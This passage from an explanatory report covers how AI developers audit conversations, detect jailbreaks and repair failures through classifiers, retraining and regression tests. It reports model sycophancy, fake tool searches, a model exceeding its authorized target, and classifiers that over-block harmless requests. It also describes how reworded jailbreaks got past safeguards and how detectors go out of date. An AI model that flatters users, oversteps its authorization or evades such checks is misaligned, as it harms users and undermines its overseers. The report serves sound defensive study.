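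Drug researchers make a similar comparison. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared how often people voluntarily reported reactions to two eye medicines, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with the rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. AI developers could publish the same kind of ratio, using failures per million conversations.

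In a random audit of conversations with Claude, *Who's in Charge?* found that 0.076% contained answers with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At the 0.076% rate, an audit of only 1,000 conversations would have about a 47% chance of containing no answers with severe potential for distortion.

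A small model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, keeping almost 90% of the relevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The grades are accurate enough to show that these failures exist and roughly how common they are, but small differences between models or months could easily be grading errors.

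The study also shows how relying on rated conversations can mislead. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have gotten worse, but users may also have changed. For example, if better models made fewer basic mistakes, users would complain about those less, and other problems would make up a larger share of the ratings. A random sample from each month would have avoided this problem with the ratings, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, which protects users but makes past failures harder to measure.

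Checking conversations one at a time can miss danger that builds up over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. An audit could use similar notes to follow a risk across conversations, but the company would then store more information about people at their most vulnerable.

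### Looking for patterns with Clio

Human auditors have to read private conversations, some of them distressing, and could never read more than a tiny share. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, has language models do most of the reading instead. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The software groups conversations with similar summaries.
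3. It drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another model removes any description that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

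Anthropic has used Clio to find failures that users were unlikely to report. Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged conversations about résumés, ordinary programming and the game Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which the company's rules forbid. A user who got a forbidden translation had no reason to complain, and one whose résumé conversation was flagged may not have known. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

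The team found the classifier errors by comparing the classifiers' flags with another model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two mostly agreed across groups of conversations (r = 0.71), and the team investigated the groups where they differed. This method can't find a failure that both the model and the classifiers miss.

Clio is also poor at finding rare failures. If a group needed at least 50 conversations and a failure occurred in one conversation in a million, the sample would need about 50 million conversations. Analyzing that many would cost roughly $24,000, which a large company can afford, but the failures would also have to be similar enough for Clio to group them. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a problem is absent.

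Long conversations seem a better target because Clio can record the number of exchanges in each. A developer could check whether concerning answers are more common in long conversations than in short ones on the same topic.

Clio's privacy protections depend on what Anthropic uses it for. When Anthropic checked results from 5,000 real conversations, it found no private information in the final descriptions. But for safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. This lets staff investigate dangerous behavior, but it gives users less privacy in the searches most likely to find serious failures.

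Outsiders have had only limited access. Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 but saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could not block findings just because they were inconvenient, though it did alter or remove a few categories that described how users got around safeguards. According to Anthropic's appendix, the pilot included no data from business or API customers, so it could not reveal failures in those products.

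The process was slow and expensive, partly because Anthropic's staff reviewed every category by hand. Mistakes were also hard to catch, since nobody could read the conversations behind a category. The outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

Researchers from Imperial College London audited the pilot's privacy protections and could not identify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations and recovered private details in up to 65% of cases. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that only formal mathematical guarantees would protect users adequately. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees but found them difficult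 to apply to written descriptions.

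## How findings change safeguards and tests

After confirming a failure, a developer has to choose a repair. Some repairs take hours but are easy to get around, while others take months or block a lot of harmless use. The developer can also turn the failure into a test for later versions of the model, though even a large collection of such tests can't show how often the model fails overall.

### Six ways to repair a failure

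The speeds in this table are rough, because developers rarely publish them.

| Repair | Usual speed | What it stops | Harmless use it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact prompt | Hours | Copies of the prompt and perhaps a few close variants | Very little |
| Retrain a safety classifier | A day to several weeks | The technique and many of its variants | Requests that resemble the attack |
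| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Potentially the behavior in any setting | Can make the model overcautious or less capable |
| Limit a feature | Hours to days | Failures that depend on the feature | Everyone who needs the feature |
| Change the documentation | Hours | Nothing directly | None |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every failure of that model | Everything people used it for |

Limiting a feature can be a crude fix. To stop calculator hacking, a developer could remove the browser tool whenever a request involves arithmetic. That would end the fake searches, but the model could no longer look up today's exchange rate for someone working out a price. Changing the documentation takes less work, but OLMo could keep giving legal advice after its model card advised against it. Withdrawal is the most drastic option. When Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline, even people who had never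 asked it about software lost access.

Developers often apply a quick fix while they prepare a better one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling back the update. For most jailbreaks, the practical options are to block known prompts, retrain a classifier or retrain the model.

### Blocking known prompts

A 2023 update to GPT-3.5 shows that a narrow repair can work well but is easy to get around. Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks they had collected on the March, June and November versions of the model. Prompts from the largest families succeeded 69% of the time in March and 67% in June, but only 10% in November, when about 71% of these prompts had success rates below 10%.

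The new safeguard, which OpenAI had not announced, seems to have detected the jailbreak prompts themselves. The November version refused the blocked prompts even when the researchers paired them with a harmless question, such as a simple sum. It answered about 42% of the test questions without a jailbreak, so adding one of these prompts usually made an answer less likely.

But small changes in wording restored much of the prompts' lost success. Average success rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the rewording method. For the most effective prompt, it rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but any safeguard that relies on recognizing particular wording has the same weakness.

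### Learning from one example

A developer can cover more variants by generating its own training examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies:

1. The developer observes one successful example of each strategy.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at many different harmful requests.
3. The developer trains a classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts. The classifier checks each prompt before the main model answers it.
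4. The researchers try new attacks that use the same strategies, and then variants that the classifier has never seen.

Across three models, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for strategies it had seen and 93.6% for unseen variants. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before the retraining, about four of the first kind and 64 of the second would still work.

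When the classifier trained only on the original examples, 12% of attacks in the two test sets combined still succeeded. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% did. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text filters that block prompts matching certain patterns. Filters written from one example per strategy cut the success rate of those strategies more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective on the variants.

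Every method increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the retrained classifier did so the least. The test may slightly understate the classifier's increase, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing both came from WildChat. A classifier trained on one product's traffic might make more mistakes on another's.

The researchers also chose the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until something works. The method can't start until somebody notices the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn that a fast response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage. A fast response is more useful when an attacker needs many exchanges, or tries a jailbreak on something trivial before using it for anything dangerous.

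### How detectors go out of date

A classifier that works well today may miss next year's jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures this decline with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 JailbreakChat prompts, sampled according to simulated user preferences and paired with different harmful requests. Most of the rest are manually checked prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. The harmless prompts come from WildChat.

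The researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Paying people to label new prompts every week would be expensive, so they tried having the detector label its own training data:

1. People label the first month's prompts, and the first detector trains on them.
2. During the next week, the detector labels every new prompt as harmless or a jailbreak.
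3. The new prompts join the training data, with the detector's labels treated as correct.
4. A new detector trains on all the data so far and takes over for the following week.

This procedure cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set to block one harmless prompt in 1,000. Retraining every week on correct labels did no better.

Self-labeling works when jailbreaks change gradually. If someone slightly modifies a known prompt, the detector still recognizes it, and training on the modified version prepares the detector for the next change. Self-labeling also needs enough human labels at the start. A detector that began with one week of human labels and was retrained every two months did no better than one that was never retrained.

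The labels could be much worse in a real product if jailbreaks are rarer there than in this dataset, where they make up about 17% of prompts. Suppose that one real prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and that the detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. In 10 million prompts, it would flag about 1,000 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless prompts. Roughly ten out of 11 "jailbreak" labels would be wrong, and the next detector would be trained on them. A developer could reduce this problem by having people check a sample of the flagged prompts.

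A completely new kind of attack causes the opposite error. The detector labels it harmless, and the next version is trained on that label. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks from two automated attack programs that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the self-labeling detector caught only 10% of those from one program and 14% of those from the other.

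*Active monitoring*, the paper's second method, looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. A moderation tool picks out prompts that received a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request that came with it.
3. The system tries the suspected jailbreak with ten other requests, each about a different kind of harm.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

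This method caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two programs. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a worse result than the self-labeling detector's. That false positive rate is too high for automatic retraining, but analysts could review the flagged prompts and add the real jailbreaks to the training data.

Active monitoring can't prevent the first harmful answer, because that answer triggers the check. It also misses most narrow jailbreaks by design, since a jailbreak that unlocks only one behavior won't produce five kinds of harm.

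### Updating classifiers in live products

More recent systems automate much of this work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it receives prompts unlike its training data. In half of the tests, it needed no more than two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, for example every week or month. This is an easy way to keep up with public jailbreaks, but it misses prompts shared only on a private Discord server.

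*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a safety classifier sold by the security company Sangfor. Staff learn of failures from customers, live traffic, red teaming and public forums. Once they have confirmed a failure and collected at least 30 examples of it, AI models write about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmless prompts that often resemble the harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything on the subject.

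A repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026, the system repaired 14 of 15 new kinds of failure without engineers having to take over. These repair times begin when staff started to confirm a failure, so they exclude any time customers had already been encountering it.

Retraining also removed many false positives. In a test of role-play requests, the original classifier blocked 67% of harmless prompts. The retrained version blocked 1.7% of them and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones.

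The one repair that failed was for an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the AI models that write the examples, which are weak in such languages. Speakers of these languages may therefore wait longer for a repair as well as for the first report.

Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard* on their failures. It never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because the requests looked like ordinary text and did not trigger an update. The researchers were comparing a rival method with their own company's product, but the result makes sense, since harmful requests can be worded normally. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still lists generalizing to new attack strategies as an important challenge for such classifiers.

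Sometimes a finding shows that a safeguard's whole design needs to change. Further attacks on Anthropic's older Constitutional Classifiers revealed two kinds of weakness, partly because one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the answer by itself. Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Later versions added a first check that uses the main model's internal signals and needs little compute, so the more compute-intensive classifier examines only about 5.5% of traffic.

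Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence of improvement. But the two intermediate versions had about half the old rate, which makes a real improvement more likely.

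The final version also refused only 0.050% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older design, and needed only 3.5% as much extra computing power. So a safeguard can become harder to break without blocking more harmless requests, at least when a better design is available.

Fable 5's biology safeguards needed fixing because they flagged harmless questions. At launch, Anthropic deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It believed that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

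In August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out permitted uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers still couldn't use it for much of their work.

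Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked dangerous requests, but it did not publish the share that got through before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 85% drop came entirely from greater accuracy or partly from accepting more risk. By contrast, the cyber classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report blocked the reported technique but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

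### Retraining the model itself

A classifier can block dangerous answers, but it works poorly against a model's flattery or fabrications. To fix those failures, the developer usually has to change the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that retraining a leading model is expensive and slow, so the model's built-in defenses are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates part of this process. Its AI agent starts with one example of bad behavior and proposes other kinds of prompts that might cause it. The agent then generates test cases and harmless counterparts, and retrains the model on a mixture of these and general training data. The harmless cases matter because a model that learned to reject every correction from a user would be less sycophantic but would also stick to its own mistakes.

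The repair reduced the failure rate of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on an outside sycophancy test from 68% to 42%, with little change in general ability. Llama-3.1-8B lost other abilities so easily that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them, and its sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the safety examples to a model's main training instead of repairing a finished model.

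In a later project, Anthropic had Claude search for training methods to fix ten kinds of alignment failure. It found a fix for each without reducing the models' capabilities. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not used during the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Automating the search could make retraining much faster, though a developer would still need to find the failure first and check the new model for side effects.

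### What regression tests show

After repairing a failure, the developer can keep it as a *regression test* and rerun it on each new version to check whether the failure has come back. A later update can easily undo a repair by accident, especially if the people making the update don't know about the original report.

As with bounty reports, one run of a regression test is rarely enough. If a failure that used to occur in 10% of runs returned at the same rate, the developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer should also test similar harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would pass many regression tests.

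Sangfor scores its classifier from 0 to 100, penalizing both missed attacks and false positives. It normally releases a new version only if that version scores at least 95 on the latest failure and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

OpenAI also turns incidents into tests, as it did after GPT-4o's flattery. Another incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the live product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is strong evidence of improvement on this kind of task, but by the rule of three, no failures in 100 independent cases would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

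### Why found failures can't give the overall rate

A collection of past failures gives a biased picture because it includes only cases where a model failed. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks in its GPT-5.5 system card around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

This selection can even make a model seem to improve when nothing has changed. If a model has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs a prompt, a developer who runs 1,000 prompts once each will see about 100 failures. If the developer saves those 100 prompts and reruns them on the same model, only about ten will fail, which could be mistaken for a 90% drop in the failure rate. The developer can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old model on the saved prompts and comparing the new model with that result.

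Training against the collection causes a second problem. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations and fails in 10,000 of them. The developer collects 200 of these failures, all of which the old model reliably repeats, and trains a new version to fix them. This training also prevents 3,000 of the 10,000 failures in ordinary use.

| | Failures among the 200 collected cases | Failures in 10 million conversations |
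|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 200 (100%) | 10,000 (0.1%) |
| After the repair | 0 (0%) | 7,000 (0.07%) |

Before the repair, the failure rate on the collection of 200 cases is 1,000 times the true rate. After the repair, the model fails none of those cases, although 70% of the failures remain. The 200 cases alone are not enough to calculate either true rate.

Real repairs show a similar gap. In one experiment with the A3 agent, the retrained Qwen model gave sycophantic answers in 5.3% of the agent's own test cases and 42% on the outside test. The agent had kept its own test cases out of training and chosen types of cases that differed from the training examples. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so the repair may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who saw only the first result would have been far too optimistic.

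Old tests also become less informative as models improve. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that recent models had scored almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content. The test no longer usefully measured progress, so the company made a harder one, although the old test could still catch a serious regression.

To estimate the overall rate, the developer needs to audit a fresh random sample of conversations with the repaired model, none of which played a part in designing or training the repair. To compare two versions, it needs a sample from each. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations per version is roughly

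n = 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)^2,

where p1 and p2 are the failure rates before and after the repair. With rates of 0.1% and 0.07%, n is about 148,000.

False alarms are a problem here too. If an automated checker wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, its false alarms would outnumber the roughly 104 real failures in the second sample. People would therefore need to review the flagged conversations, and some unflagged ones to estimate how many failures the checker missed.

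A random sample of ordinary conversations includes few determined attackers. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, the developer also needs to test against attacks from people whose earlier attempts were not used to make the fix. Anthropic did this in one test of its newer classifiers, though with recorded attacks rather than live ones. It used about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work it had never used for training.
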